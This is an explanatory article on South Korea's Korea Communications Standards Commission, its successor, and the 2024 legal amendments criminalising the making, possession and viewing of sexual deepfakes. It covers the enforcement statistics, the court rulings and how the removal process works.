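# The Korea Communications Standards Commission and South Korea's 2024 laws against sexual deepfakes

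## The 2024 deepfake crisis and the bodies that had to respond

The Korea Communications Standards Commission (KCSC) was the South Korean body that reviewed broadcasts and online posts from 2008 until October 2025. When its members judged online material unlawful or harmful, they issued a "correction request", a formal request that a service delete the material or that an internet provider block access to it. The Commission became a focus of national politics in August 2024, when South Koreans learned that users of the messaging app Telegram were making and trading fake sexual images of students, teachers and other ordinary people, nearly all of them women. South Korea's parliament, the National Assembly, changed the criminal law within weeks and widened police powers in November.

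### How the crisis unfolded

South Korea had already had one Telegram scandal, the Nth Room case of 2019 and 2020. Men running numbered chat rooms obtained personal details and intimate photographs of women and girls, by hacking among other means. They forced their victims to perform sexual acts on camera by threatening to spread this material. Viewers paid, and the higher-numbered rooms held more extreme footage. Human Rights Now, a Japanese organisation that sent a team to Seoul in September 2025 to study the Korean system, gives reported totals of about 260,000 users and 1,154 victims. Parliament responded in 2020 with new laws, including one that created the first offence aimed at sexual deepfakes.

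The Nth Room operators had to coerce people into providing real footage. By 2024, offenders could instead make sexual images using an app and a photo of someone's face from social media. The first case that year to draw wide attention emerged in the spring and involved Seoul National University graduates who had made sexual deepfakes of fellow students and other women and shared them on Telegram. It became known as the "Seoul National University Nth Room".

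Kim, in *Shades of Deepfake, Digital Sex Crimes and Minor Protection*, dates the start of the crisis proper to 19 August 2024, when a series of cases came to light, first at universities. The best-known was at Inha University. Cases among primary and secondary school pupils followed the same month, according to *경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제* (백 and 박, 2025), a study for the women and family foundation of Gyeonggi, the province around Seoul. Human Rights Watch wrote at the time that one group sharing sexual deepfakes reportedly had 220,000 members. That figure is a count of accounts, and it doesn't show how many belonged to South Koreans or how many members did more than view the images.

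On 27 August, soon after the school cases became public, President Yoon Suk Yeol ordered the authorities to investigate and root out digital sex crimes. On 28 August the Commission held an emergency meeting and the police began a crackdown that they planned to run until the following March. Kim reports that the police received 367 cases in the crackdown's first month, out of 812 for the year to that point, and had arrested 387 people.

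Activists in eye masks protested in Seoul with posters reading "repeated deepfake sex crimes, the state is an accomplice too", as shown in a photograph accompanying The Star's *South Korea permits undercover investigations of digital sex crimes targeting adults*. The protesters had some basis for the word "repeated". Human Rights Watch describes six demonstrations in 2018, when tens of thousands of women and girls marched against secret filming and the courts' leniency towards men who did it. The police record before the crisis was also poor. According to Kim, police suspended 38.2% of their investigations into sexual deepfakes in 2023, compared with 10.9% for digital sex crimes as a whole. In 52 of the 55 suspended deepfake cases, the reason involved the suspect, typically because officers could not find the person.

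### Victims and suspects

Between 1 January and 25 August 2024, 781 people sought help over deepfakes from the national support centre for victims of digital sex crimes, which the Women's Human Rights Institute of Korea runs. Newspapers quoted this figure more than any other that autumn. Of the 781 people, 288 (36.9%) were minors, and Kim adds that the number of minors had grown 4.5 times in two years.

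Those figures end just as the publicity began. The centre helped 1,807 people in 2024 as a whole, 백 and 박 report, so if the two counts follow the same rules, more than a thousand came forward in the last four months. Of those helped over the full year, 1,754 were women and 53 were men, while 839 were in their teens or younger and 829 were in their twenties. The education ministry separately counted 617 victims in schools from January to 6 September, of whom 588 were pupils, 27 were teachers and two were other staff.

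It is hard to tell how much of the rise reflects more offending and how much reflects more reporting. Police received between 156 and 180 reports a year from 2021 to 2023. For 2024, 백 and 박 give 964 and Human Rights Now gives 1,202; the lower figure may not cover the whole year. Either way, reports rose at least fivefold, and some of the increase must come from people who would have stayed silent a year earlier. Minors may still be under-counted, because police rules require officers, in principle, to notify a minor's legal representative about an investigation. Kim describes young victims who decided not to file a complaint when they learned that their parents would hear of it.

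The suspects were even younger, with teenagers making up 80.35% of them in 2024 and people in their twenties another 15.69%, according to Human Rights Now. In the first half of 2025 the teenage share fell to 59.52%, while the share in their twenties doubled to 32.73%. So the typical case in 2024 was closer to a schoolboy targeting someone he knew than to the Nth Room, with its paying customers. An older Korean expression for the practice translates roughly as "humiliating an acquaintance", which 백 and 박 object to because it reflects the offender's point of view.

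### What counts as a sexual deepfake

Sexual deepfakes fall under Article 14-2, which dates from 2020, of the Act on Special Cases Concerning the Punishment of Sexual Crimes (the Sexual Crimes Punishment Act). The article applies when someone edits, synthesises or processes an image, video or audio recording of a person's face, body or voice, against that person's will, into a form capable of arousing sexual desire or shame. The statute's term is usually translated as "false video", but it also covers still pictures and sound. The definition does not require the use of artificial intelligence, so it includes crude cut-and-paste images.

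Korean law treats secretly filmed material and deepfakes separately. Article 14 of the same Act covers secretly filmed material. It prohibits filming someone's body without consent, and distributing the footage against the person's will even if he or she agreed to the filming. A deepfake may involve no wrongful filming, because it is often made from a holiday photo that the victim posted herself.

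A separate statute, the Act on the Protection of Children and Youth against Sex Offenses (the Youth Protection Act), covers child sexual abuse material and carries heavier penalties. It applies to sexual depictions of a child or adolescent, or of any person or representation clearly recognisable as one, whether or not the child consented. The Constitutional Court rejected a challenge in 2015 that this wording was too vague. Someone who makes a sexual deepfake of a fourteen-year-old can therefore be prosecuted under the Youth Protection Act. Many of the victims in 2024 were school students, so the Act is relevant to a large share of that year's cases.

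백 and 박 point out two ways in which the everyday meaning of "sexual deepfake" is wider than the statute. If someone posts a woman's ordinary photograph and personal details next to a sex video of somebody else, so that viewers take her for the person in the video, Article 14-2 does not apply because no one has edited her image. They also doubt that it covers a picture that an AI system generates from scratch to resemble a particular person, because no original recording of that person exists to be "edited".

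### What the Commission was

Parliament created two bodies with similar names in 2008. The Korea Communications Commission (KCC) was a government regulator that licensed broadcasters and supervised telecommunications businesses. The *Act on the Establishment and Operation of Korea Communications Commission* (2008), in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's translation, places it under the President as a central administrative agency whose members are public officials. Article 18 of the same Act set up the Korea Communications Standards Commission (KCSC), which was to "perform its duties independently" and took over content review from two older bodies, one for broadcasting and one for the internet.

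The KCSC had nine members on three-year terms, three of them full-time. The President appointed all nine: three of his own choosing, three recommended by the Assembly's Speaker after talks with the party floor leaders, and three recommended by the relevant parliamentary committee. Seats therefore stayed empty whenever the parties or the President were slow. When the fifth set of members took office, Cha reported in *'Controversy over Delayed Launch' Korea Communications Standards Commission to "Improve Laws* that the Commission itself complained of late starts with each new set.

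People long disputed whether the Commission was a private body or a state agency. The Act barred serving public officials, except judges and educational officials, from membership. Human Rights Now explains that members and staff worked as private citizens, out of concern for freedom of expression, and that the Commission acted only after publication. On this view, its correction requests were only requests.

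Park, a law professor at Korea University, describes the Commission in *Administrative Internet Censorship by KCSC* as an administrative body that monitors and censors the internet. The abstract of *방송통신심의위원회의 인터넷행정검열*, an article with the same title in Korean, says that issuing "requests" let commissioners ask whether content was "sound" rather than whether it was lawful. It adds that people whose posts were removed had little chance to appeal because the commissioners did not notify them.

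In case 2011Hun-Ga13, the Constitutional Court treated the Commission as a state administrative agency and its correction requests as an exercise of public power, but upheld its power to make them. WILMap, a Stanford database of laws on online intermediaries, records that the Court upheld even the phrase "sound communications ethics" because other provisions could narrow its scope. The critics seem to have been right about the Commission's status, since it is hard to call a body private when it was created by statute, its members are appointed by the President and its budget is public money. But their concern about vague standards has much less force for sexual deepfakes, which are unlawful on any reading, than for political speech.

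A single image could involve three sets of officials. The police looked for whoever had made or shared it, and the Commission decided whether to request its removal. The regulator oversaw the company that ran the platform, including whether it had met its legal duties. None of the three could do the others' work, so copies could stay online after an arrest, and a fast decision by the Commission did not help identify a suspect.

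### The reorganisation of October 2025

Public attention moved on after the martial law declaration of December 2024, the impeachment that followed and a change of government. The new government then rebuilt both bodies. On 1 October 2025 the regulator relaunched as the Korea Media and Communications Commission (KMCC), with seven members in place of five and with media functions from the science ministry, as MLex's *Restructured communications regulator becomes Korea Media Communications Commission* (2025) summarised. The KCSC gave way to a successor commission on the same day. English-language reports use several translations for each:

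| Role | Until October 2025 | Since October 2025 | Other English names in the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews content | KCSC (방송통신심의위원회) | Successor commission (방송미디어통신심의위원회) | Broadcast Media Communications Review Committee; BMCRC; still often KCSC |
| Regulates broadcasters and platforms | KCC (방송통신위원회) | KMCC (방송미디어통신위원회) | Broadcast Media Telecommunications Commission; BMCC |

The second change altered the chair's status as well as the body's name, though Human Rights Now treats it as a renaming and notes that the body kept its English abbreviation. The KCSC's chair was a civilian, whereas the successor's chair is a political appointee who must go through a confirmation hearing in the Assembly, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Approves Appointment of Ko Kwangheon as BMCRC Chairperson* (2026). In this respect, the body, whose status had long been disputed, is now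 closer to the state.

Reports disagree on when the successor commission began work, largely because "began work" can refer to different events. The commission legally existed from 1 October 2025, but it had no full panel. Ko Kwang-heon, a former newspaper executive and the President's nominee, began a term as a member on 29 December. In early January, DigitalToday (2026) reported from a New Year reception that the head of the responsible parliamentary committee was still promising to settle the Assembly's choices the following week. The ninth seat stayed empty until 11 March 2026. DigitalToday (2026) gives that date as the start of all nine terms, but the December date for Ko looks more reliable, since The Asia Business Daily also has his term ending on 28 December 2028.

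The full panel met on 12 March 2026 and elected Ko as its candidate for chair. He took office on 16 April and conceded in his inaugural address that reviews had "been suspended for a long time", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Koh Kwangheon, Inaugural Chairman of the Broadcast Media and Communications Review Committee* (2026). The most defensible starting date is therefore 12 March 2026, more than five months after the KCSC ceased to exist, with normal operation some weeks later at the earliest. By 8 October 2026 Ko was reporting to the Assembly's committee on the commission's work, as shown in photographs by 곽 (2026), in *[포토] 업무보고하는 고광헌 방송미디어통신심의위원회 위원장*.

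### The legal steps of 2024

- 26 September: the National Assembly passed an amendment to the Sexual Crimes Punishment Act that made it a crime to possess, buy, store or watch a sexual deepfake.
- 10 October: the cabinet approved the amendment.
- 16 October: the government promulgated it, together with amendments to the Youth Protection Act and to the Sexual Violence Prevention Act, which governs support for victims.
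- 14 November: the Assembly voted to allow undercover investigations where the victims are adults, with 272 of the 273 members present in favour. All 281 members present for a second vote backed a change to the law on information networks that lets the police request the deletion of sexual deepfakes.

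## What the law now punishes: making, possessing and watching

The amendment to the Sexual Crimes Punishment Act, Act No. 20459, took effect on 16 October 2024, the day it was promulgated. It made keeping or watching sexual deepfakes an offence and raised the penalties for making and distributing them. Oh reported the original 2020 penalties in *Face Synthesis 'Deepfake' Video Crimes Punishable by Up to 5 Years Imprisonment*, and 백 and 박 reproduce the current text.

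| Conduct | Before 16 October 2024 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Making | Up to 5 years or 50 million won, if the maker intended to distribute | Up to 7 years or 50 million won, whatever the maker intended |
| Distributing | Up to 5 years or 50 million won | Up to 7 years or 50 million won |
| Distributing online for profit | Up to 7 years | At least 3 years |
| Possessing, buying, storing or watching | No offence if the person shown was an adult | Up to 3 years or 30 million won (about $22,500) |
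| Threatening someone with a sexual deepfake | No specific offence | At least 1 year, or at least 3 if the threat forces the victim to do something |

Prosecutors used to have to prove that the maker intended to distribute the image. Han Min-kyung's study of 124 first-instance judgments, as summarised by 백 and 박, found that this requirement often decided the verdict because judges interpreted it strictly. A man who kept sexual images of a colleague on his laptop could say he had never meant to show anyone, and the prosecution had to disprove it.

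Prosecutors no longer have to prove that someone who made a sexual deepfake intended to distribute it. In September 2026 the Seoul Northern District Court sentenced a 30-year-old Chinese student to 18 months in prison for making 1,141 sexual deepfakes of seven people, some of them colleagues in his university laboratory. Park Han-na (2026), in *International student gets 18 months for creating 1,100 deepfakes of colleagues*, reports that the court found no evidence of distribution. Under the old wording, prosecutors would have needed other evidence that he planned to distribute the files. They had asked for three years, but the judge took account of his confession and clean record. The maximum for habitual making is ten and a half years, because the article allows the sentence to be increased by half for repeat conduct.

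"Distributing" includes selling, renting, giving and publicly showing the material. It also covers spreading an image against the will of the person shown, even if that person agreed to the image at first.

The rule on threats may not fully cover offenders who only pretend to have a deepfake. In June 2025 the Supreme Court (대법원, 2025) held that under an earlier version of the rule, which applied only to filmed material, the images must really exist and must show the victim. If judges read the deepfake rule the same way, an offender who has no deepfake commits only the lesser crime of ordinary intimidation. 백 and 박 note that offenders do make such empty threats.

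### When the victim is a minor

The Youth Protection Act is much harsher. Making child sexual exploitation material carries a prison sentence of five years to life. Distributing it carries at least three years, and buying, possessing or watching it carries at least one, with no option of a fine. The October 2024 amendments also raised the minimum sentence for threatening a minor with such material from one year to three, and for coercion from three years to five, according to The Korea Times' *Parliamentary committee passes bill imposing imprisonment*.

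But many sexual deepfakes of minors probably fall outside that Act. In August 2025 the Supreme Court (대법원, 2025) considered two pictures of the same young victim. One combined the victim's face with the naked body of an unknown woman, and the other was a photograph the defendant had altered in a sexual way. The Court held that no actual child "appears" in a deepfake, because its maker created the image. A deepfake can still qualify as a representation clearly recognisable as a child, but only if it depicts sexual activity. Judges must then weigh factors such as the figure's apparent age and physical development, the real person's age and identity, and how the picture came to be made.

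The Court agreed with the lower courts that neither picture qualified, and left the defendant with a conviction under Article 14-2 instead. Making a picture that qualifies carries at least five years in prison, while the maximum under Article 14-2 is now seven years. Someone who only views a qualifying picture faces at least a year in prison, but may receive a fine instead if the picture falls under Article 14-2.

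### Possessing and watching

Before the amendment, the law applied to viewers only if the material came under the Youth Protection Act, as Jo and Jang explained in *Ex-Girlfriend and Unspecified Women's Sexual Exploitation 'Deepfake' Viewers Cannot Be Punished*. Paragraph 4 of Article 14-2 now applies to anyone who possesses, buys, stores or watches a sexual deepfake.

The law defines the material as it does for makers, including copies of copies. It considers the will of the person shown, so permission from the original photographer is no defence. Any one of the four acts is enough. Streaming a video without saving it counts as watching, and a person who saves a file without opening it may still possess it.

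On 25 September 2024 the Assembly's Legislation and Judiciary Committee added the word "knowingly" to paragraph 4, to protect people who stored or viewed material without realising what it was, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Possession and Viewing of Deepfake Sexual Crime Material Punished* (2024). Critics thought the word would clash with the wording of existing law, and the opposition submitted an amendment to delete it before the plenary vote on 26 September. The bill then passed without the word, with 241 votes in favour, none against and eight abstentions, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Possession or Viewing of Deepfake Sexual Exploitation Material Punishable by Imprisonment*.

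The word is not in the enacted text. Some reporters missed this late change. *Assembly passes bills to toughen punishment for deepfake sex crimes* (Jung Min-kyung, 2024) still described a clause protecting people who had viewed the material "unknowingly". The Asia Business Daily noticed the deletion but concluded from it that a person can now be punished without knowing that a video is a deepfake.

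Deleting the word "knowingly" almost certainly did not make it a crime to possess a sexual deepfake unknowingly. Under Article 13 of South Korea's Criminal Act, people do not commit an offence if they are unaware of the facts that constitute it, unless a statute provides otherwise, and Article 14-2 does not. The parallel offence of possessing secretly filmed material also omits "knowingly". An older offence of possessing child sexual material included the word, as the Supreme Court (대법원, 2023) quoted it, so lawmakers had precedents for both including and omitting it. In 2026 the Supreme Court (대법원, 2026) said that possession of a sexual deepfake begins when someone takes control of the material knowing what it is. The deletion therefore probably makes little difference in court.

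Korean courts accept a weaker form of intent, in which a person recognises that something is probably true and goes ahead anyway. A member of a chat room devoted to fake images of students at a named university would struggle to claim ignorance, while someone who comes across a realistic clip on an ordinary pornography site has a much better defence.

Accidental viewing is common enough to matter. The Korean Institute of Criminology and Justice surveyed 2,145 secondary school students for the education ministry in November 2024. 백 and 박 report that 4.7% of them had seen a sexual deepfake. Of those, 10.9% said that a friend had shown them one on a phone, and 8.9% had seen one in a group chat with friends. A student who glances at a friend's screen without warning commits no offence, but she probably does if she recognises what the video is and keeps watching. Likewise, if a messaging app saves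 a deepfake automatically, the phone's owner becomes liable on noticing the file and deciding to keep it.

### Files saved before the law changed

The 2026 ruling concerned a man who saved 113 sexual recordings between December 2014 and May 2020, all filmed or distributed without the consent of the women shown. Between May 2019 and December 2020 he also made or saved 195 sexual deepfakes, including one with the face of a woman in his university year. He still had all these files when investigators seized them on 16 December 2024. Possessing such recordings had become a crime on 19 May 2020, and possessing sexual deepfakes had become one two months before the seizure.

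The Gwangju High Court, sitting in Jeju, acquitted him of both possession charges in December 2025 (case 2025No71). The judges reasoned that possessing the files was legal when he began to possess them. To convict him, they required proof that after each law took effect he had done something new to maintain or strengthen his control over the files, rather than just leaving them where they were.

On 30 April 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned that judgment and sent the case back. It treated possession as a continuing offence, which lasts as long as the person keeps the material under his control. A new offence cannot apply to conduct before it took effect, so the acquittals were correct for the earlier periods. But possession after that date is punishable without any new act. The man was therefore liable for possessing the recordings from 19 May 2020 onward and the deepfakes from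 16 October 2024 onward.

This makes old collections much easier to prosecute. It is also hard on anyone who had files on an old phone in October 2024, because the law allowed no time to delete them after promulgation. The Assembly's heavily publicized vote three weeks earlier had given people some warning. The ruling does not settle whether someone who has forgotten about a file still legally possesses it. It also does not cover past viewing, because watching ends when the viewer stops.

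### People who do not exist

Article 14-2 requires a real victim, and image generators have made that harder to prove. Jung (2026), in *Korea moves to criminalize AI-generated sexual content of fictional people*, describes a case in Goyang, a city near Seoul. Prosecutors accused a man of sharing sexual deepfakes in a Telegram chat room, and his lawyer replied that AI had generated the women. The district court acquitted him because the evidence did not prove that any of the women were real.

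Huh Young, a lawmaker from the governing Democratic Party, and nine colleagues have introduced a bill to close this gap. It would cover AI-generated sexual material showing a fictional person who could be mistaken for a real one. As under Article 14-2, making or distributing such material would carry up to seven years in prison, and possessing or watching it up to three. By August 2026 the bill had reached a subcommittee of the Legislation and Judiciary Committee for detailed review.

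The sponsors are right that proof is difficult, because investigators often cannot trace the woman in a picture and a defendant can easily claim she isn't real. But the bill would solve this by dropping the basis of the offence, the use of a person's image against her will, which cannot happen to an invented person. The law on information networks already punishes anyone who distributes obscene images online, whether or not the people in them exist, with up to a year in prison or a fine of 10 million won. The bill would therefore most affect people who make or keep such images privately, where the argument from harm is weakest.

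It is also unclear whether the bill would help with the gap 백 and 박 identified for AI-generated likenesses of real women, since those women are not fictional.

### Undercover investigations

Police usually have to infiltrate closed chat rooms to catch the people who trade images there. Until the Assembly's vote in November 2024, officers could investigate undercover only when the victims were minors, so they could not go undercover in a room that traded images of adult university students. The amendment extended this power to digital sex crimes against adults. Officers need a request from a prosecutor and approval from a court, according to The Star's *When adults too need protection* (2024).

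The Youth Protection Act had already become more flexible in October, allowing officers who conceal that they are police in cases involving minors to obtain approval afterwards. Ryu Bu-gon, a scholar whose work 백 and 박 review, has suggested going further by considering covert online searches of suspects' devices, which French and German law allow for certain serious crimes.

### Suspects and sentences

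The number of suspects rose sharply in 2024, and so did the proportion who were teenagers, as police figures in 백 and 박 show:

| Year | Suspects | Teenagers | Teenage share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 78 | 51 | 65.4% |
| 2022 | 85 | 52 | 61.2% |
| 2023 | 120 | 91 | 75.8% |
| 2024, to 25 October | 506 | 411 | 81.2% |

Police detained 23 of the 506 people to await trial, though English-language reports often describe the whole group as "arrested". Of the 411 teenagers, 78 were under 14 and so too young for criminal punishment in South Korea.

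In *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace*, Jung (2026) gives police figures for a 2025 crackdown on online sex crimes of every kind. Police caught 3,557 people, including 1,761 teenagers (49.5%, although the article prints 47.6%). Deepfakes were the largest category, with 1,553 cases, or 35.2% of the total, and more than 90% of the suspects in those cases were in their teens or twenties. Because the overall figures include other crimes, the lower teenage share doesn't mean that deepfake offenders were getting older. The figures don't separate people who only watched the images from those who made or shared them, so they cannot show how often police use the new offence.

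Before the amendment, most people whom police investigated did not go to prison. In 2023, according to Kim, police sent 71 of 144 cases under Article 14-2 to prosecutors, and the suspect was in detention in only two of those 71. 백 and 박 cite court data on 87 defendants from June 2020 to June 2024. Judges suspended the prison sentences of 34, imprisoned 24 and fined 14.

Academic studies of judgments found similar leniency, though their imprisonment rates differ. Han found that 48.8% of 129 defendants received suspended sentences and 22% went to prison. Cho Hye-min, who read 152 first-instance judgments, found a suspended sentence rate of 47.2% and an imprisonment rate of 42.8%. Cho's sample included people also convicted under other laws, which may explain the higher imprisonment rate. Nearly all of these sentences must predate October 2024, so they provide a baseline for judging the new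 maximum sentences but not evidence of their effect.

### Should viewers be criminals?

Supporters of the new offence argue that viewers create the demand. People join these rooms to see the images, and makers perform for that audience even when nobody pays. Viewers can also hurt victims directly. 백 and 박 list contact from acquaintances who have seen the material as the first kind of further harm, and one victim of secret filming said colleagues and friends repeatedly asked whether she was the woman in the video. Consistency is another argument for the offence, since watching secretly filmed material had been a crime since 2020.

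Enforcement is difficult. Police caught 506 suspects nationwide in almost ten months of 2024, far fewer than the number of accounts in a single large Telegram group, and most viewers will never be investigated. But police don't have to catch viewers in the act. If they seize a phone for another reason, they can use the files on it as evidence, and under the Supreme Court's ruling it hardly matters when the owner saved them. Possession is therefore fairly easy to prove, but watching is hard to prove because streaming leaves much less evidence.

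It may also be hard to prove that viewers knew what they were watching, because realistic deepfakes are hard to recognise and a viewer may honestly believe that a video shows a consenting performer. Prosecutors can rely on captions, chat messages and the name of the chat room. Where none of that evidence exists, acquittal is the right result, and most of those convicted will be people in communities that advertise what they share.

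Some scholars consider the law disproportionate. Jeong Kyung-hwan, another author whom 백 and 박 review, sees a conflict with freedom of expression and wants clearer definitions of the prohibited material, the degree of alteration and the intent required. The law also sets the same three-year maximum for a single viewing as for a collection of thousands of files. However, paragraph 4 sets no minimum and allows a fine, so judges can punish the two differently. Critics could fairly ask whether watching a fake deserves the same maximum as watching a real recording, but the difference may be small for victims. In the school survey, 59.8% of students feared that people would mistake a fake for the real thing, and 72.2% feared that the images would keep spreading.

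The hardest objection to longer maximum sentences is that they will not deter teenagers who do not realise they are committing a serious offence. Cho Seung-no, a Seoul cybercrime officer whom Jung quotes, said this was true of many young suspects, who treated deepfakes as entertainment to share with friends. In the survey, however, 89.4% of students called making or spreading such images a crime that deserved punishment. Both claims may be partly true, since the students answered after three months of constant publicity and suspects have good reason to plead ignorance.

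When the researchers asked why people did it, 54.8% of the students chose "as a joke", 44.1% chose the belief that they would not get caught, and 38.2% chose light punishment. On that evidence, catching more offenders would probably do more than raising the maximum sentence again, and lessons in school deserve public money at least as much. Among the students, 85.5% asked for better prevention education and 79.8% for quick and certain punishment.

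## How the Commission reviews and removes material, and the attempts to speed it up

The Commission could not delete anything itself, so its main tool against online material was the correction request. Article 21 of the 2008 Act that created the Commission provided the legal basis for these requests, and the Ministry of Government Legislation's *Enforcement Decree of the Act on the Establishment and Operation* (2018) set out the details.

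### What a correction request is

Under Article 8 of the Decree, the Commission could send a correction request to an online service, an internet access provider or anyone who ran a message board. It could ask the recipient to delete material or block access to it, to suspend or end a user's service, or to label material as harmful to minors. The recipient had to tell the Commission immediately what it had done. The recipient or the user had 15 days to object. The Commission then had another 15 days to rule, and nobody could object a second time.

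The article contains no penalty for refusing. But if the material fell into a listed category of illegal information, the Commission could ask the regulator to order the company to stop carrying it. The Decree gives the regulator the power to issue these orders, although Human Rights Now (2026) describes the Commission as issuing them itself. Human Rights Now also says that the law on information networks makes an order compulsory for sexual deepfakes, secretly filmed material and child sexual exploitation material, and that companies that break these rules risk criminal penalties.

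| Measure | Who decides | What happens if the company refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary removal | The company, after Commission staff ask | The case goes to the commissioners |
| Correction request | The commissioners | The regulator may order the company to act |
| Regulator's order | The KCC (now the KMCC), at the Commission's request | Possible criminal penalties |
| Court order | A judge, after someone brings a case | The court can enforce it |

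So a company that received a correction request knew an order might follow. This helps explain why the Constitutional Court treated the requests as an exercise of public power, despite their name in the statute.

### From report to removal

Someone who finds a fake sexual image of herself on a website can report it to the Commission through its website, by telephone or through a channel on KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging app. She gives the address of the page and, if she can, a screenshot. She doesn't need to go to the police first, and foreigners can report too. Human Rights Now gives the telephone number as 118, but the Commission's announcements give 1377.

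Staff then check the image. They can act without a conviction or a suspect if they judge the material illegal. They may decline to act if nobody could identify the person shown, for instance because the picture shows only her back. Staff told Human Rights Now that fakes were not hard to spot, because ordinary people's faces looked unnatural on other bodies and Korean celebrities appeared to be speaking foreign languages. Some files were labelled "deepfake". Fakes may become harder to spot, since the successor commission warned in July 2026 that AI was making the images more sophisticated.

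If the image looks illegal, staff ask the website to remove it voluntarily. Operators agree in about 97% of cases, according to Human Rights Now, and South Korean operators agree almost every time when the material is a digital sex crime. Overseas services used to be much less willing, deleting only about 30% of the items the Commission raised with them in early 2020, as Koo found in *Over 7,000 Sexual Crime Reports Posted on Overseas Platforms*. In the first half of 2026, operators took voluntary action on 18,643 items, nearly double the previous year's figure, according to *올해 상반기에만 디지털성범죄 3만 3869건 삭제·접속차단* (박, 2026).

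If the website does nothing, staff send the case to a small subcommittee of commissioners. 김민아 and 안희정 (2026), in *어느 날 내가 딥페이크 피해자가 됐다*, describe the same sequence under the successor commission. The subcommittee uses electronic review, in which members decide cases online without meeting. It can decide cases almost every day, while the Decree required the full Commission to hold regular meetings only twice a month. The subcommittee then sends a correction request to the website or, if the server is abroad, asks South Korean internet providers to block access. Blocking hides the page from most people in the country but leaves the file on the server.

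The Commission aims to send operators a removal request within 24 hours of a report. Operators then take about another day to delete the image, so it may stay online for two days even when everything works, though officials often call the process "24-hour removal". After the decision, staff add a digital fingerprint of the file to a shared database so that platforms can recognise new copies, and they may pass what they know about the offender to the police.

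The student could also go to the national support centre for victims. The centre does not regulate companies, but its staff contact websites directly, and most South Korean sites delete the material within 48 hours. If a platform doubts that an image is illegal, however, the Commission has to decide.

### The emergency measures of August 2024

Most of this system existed before the crisis. The Commission had set up its digital sex crime bureau in 2019. The measures its chair, Ryu Hee-rim, announced at the emergency meeting of 28 August 2024 would mainly add capacity, according to Asia Economy's *KCSC "Deepfake Sexual Crime Reports Accepted 24/7... In Consultation with Platforms*. Counsellors would take reports of sexual deepfakes on the 1377 hotline around the clock, all year. The Commission would more than double the staff monitoring Telegram and other large social networks, use electronic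 review more to meet the 24-hour target, and refer malicious distributors to the police immediately.

The Commission also said it would recommend legislation on punishing digital sex crimes to the responsible agencies, and would meanwhile consider amending its own review rules with the help of experts. Other proposals included faster review (for example, in writing), removal before any review, and more staff.

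Only one of these ideas for faster removal clearly became law that autumn. The amendment that the Assembly passed on 14 November lets the police request the deletion of sexual deepfakes. Viet Nam News' *Republic of Korea permits undercover probes of digital sex crimes* (2024) names the regulator, not the Commission, as the recipient of these requests, which makes sense because the regulator is the one that can issue orders. But the police cannot compel deletion, and the regulator's general power to issue orders applies after the Commission has reviewed the material. The amendment therefore adds a route for urgent cases but does not seem to remove the need for commissioners.

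The other proposals have advanced mostly through changes in practice. Operators now remove material before review on a large scale, but only voluntarily, and in July 2026 the successor commission said it would make more requests for such removals. Electronic review has expanded. Staffing has changed more slowly. In September 2025 the digital sex crime bureau had about 40 people, who handled 50 to 60 consultations a day, alongside roughly 100 monitors. When the successor commission reorganised its staff in August 2026, it was still promising to add staff later.

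### Empty seats

None of these measures helps without commissioners, because only commissioners can issue a correction request. Staff can still take reports, check images and ask for voluntary removal. The Decree required the President to fill a vacancy within 30 days, but seats have stayed empty for much longer.

The fourth set of members started more than seven months late in 2018. The fifth should have started at the end of January 2021, but the opposition refused to recommend anyone until the President's office disclosed its own choices. Cha reports in *Controversy Over the Delayed Launch of the 5th Term* that about 70,000 online cases were waiting by the end of March, including about 3,300 concerning digital sex crimes. Operators had voluntarily deleted about 2,000 more, which shows both what the staff could do on their own and the limits of their power. The Commission's secretary general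 apologised to victims and said that the politicians he had written to had not replied.

Reviews stopped again in 2025, for longer, because Ryu's resignation left the Commission with too few commissioners to conduct them. According to a Pressian headline, reports of digital sex crimes that year had already passed the 2024 total by 25 September. ZDNet Korea put the number of reports at over 7,000 the next day. Human Rights Now's team visited the Commission that same week. Staff described a fast, almost daily review process, but it worked that way only when the Commission had enough commissioners.

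The full backlog was much larger. Kim Byung-jun, who leads the successor commission's team for preventing the spread of such material, said at an August 2026 debate held by Amnesty International's Korean branch that a ten-month gap had left 69,000 items unprocessed. He called it wretched to hear victims' pain and be unable to do anything, 박상혁 (2026) reported in *디지털 성범죄 대응, 차단 넘어 피해자 회복에 초점 맞춰야*. The two figures are compatible because the earlier one counted reports up to September, while Kim's covered the whole gap and probably included items that monitors had found. The new panel first met in March 2026, so the ten-month gap began around May 2025. The reorganisation of October 2025 therefore didn't cause the stoppage, though it may well have prolonged it.

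The 24-hour target does not ensure a quick decision on its own. A victim who reported an image in June 2025 to a website that ignored voluntary requests could have waited nine months for a decision.

### Sorting cases by type

On 31 August 2026 the successor commission reorganised its staff for the first time. It turned the digital sex crime bureau into a larger unit for electronic review (박, 2026, *방미심위, 디지털성범죄·마약·도박 '전자심의' 전담 조직 만든다*). Several teams used to share the work on sex crimes, but one team now handles it from the first report to the emergency response. Another team covers gambling, illegal finance and copyright infringement, and a third covers drugs and material that encourages suicide. Cases that need more discussion, such as defamation and harmful but legal content, stay with a separate bureau and go to commissioners who meet in person.

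This division is sensible, because whether a post defames someone can depend on whether it is true and whether the public needed to know it, and members should argue about that face to face. A sexual deepfake rarely raises such questions. Some of the other categories are less clear, since a post about suicide may be a plea for help and a copied clip may be fair comment. Commissioners who approve long lists of such cases online could easily miss these exceptions.

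The commission also plans to use AI and automation to support reviews. It lacks a way to keep deciding cases when seats are vacant, and reorganising staff could not have created one.

### What the caseload shows

The number of sexual deepfakes that the Commission and its successor received for review rose about twelvefold between 2021 and 2024, according to data given to the lawmaker Lee Yeon-hee and published in The Korea Herald's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026).

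| Period | Sexual deepfakes received for review |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,913 |
| 2022 | 3,574 |
| 2023 | 7,187 |
| 2024 | 23,109 |
| 2025 | 15,808 |
| January to August 2026 | 17,378 |

The 2026 figure counts all cases received, including many that commissioners had already decided, although the article's opening calls them "pending". At that pace, the 2026 total would be about 26,000, a new record.

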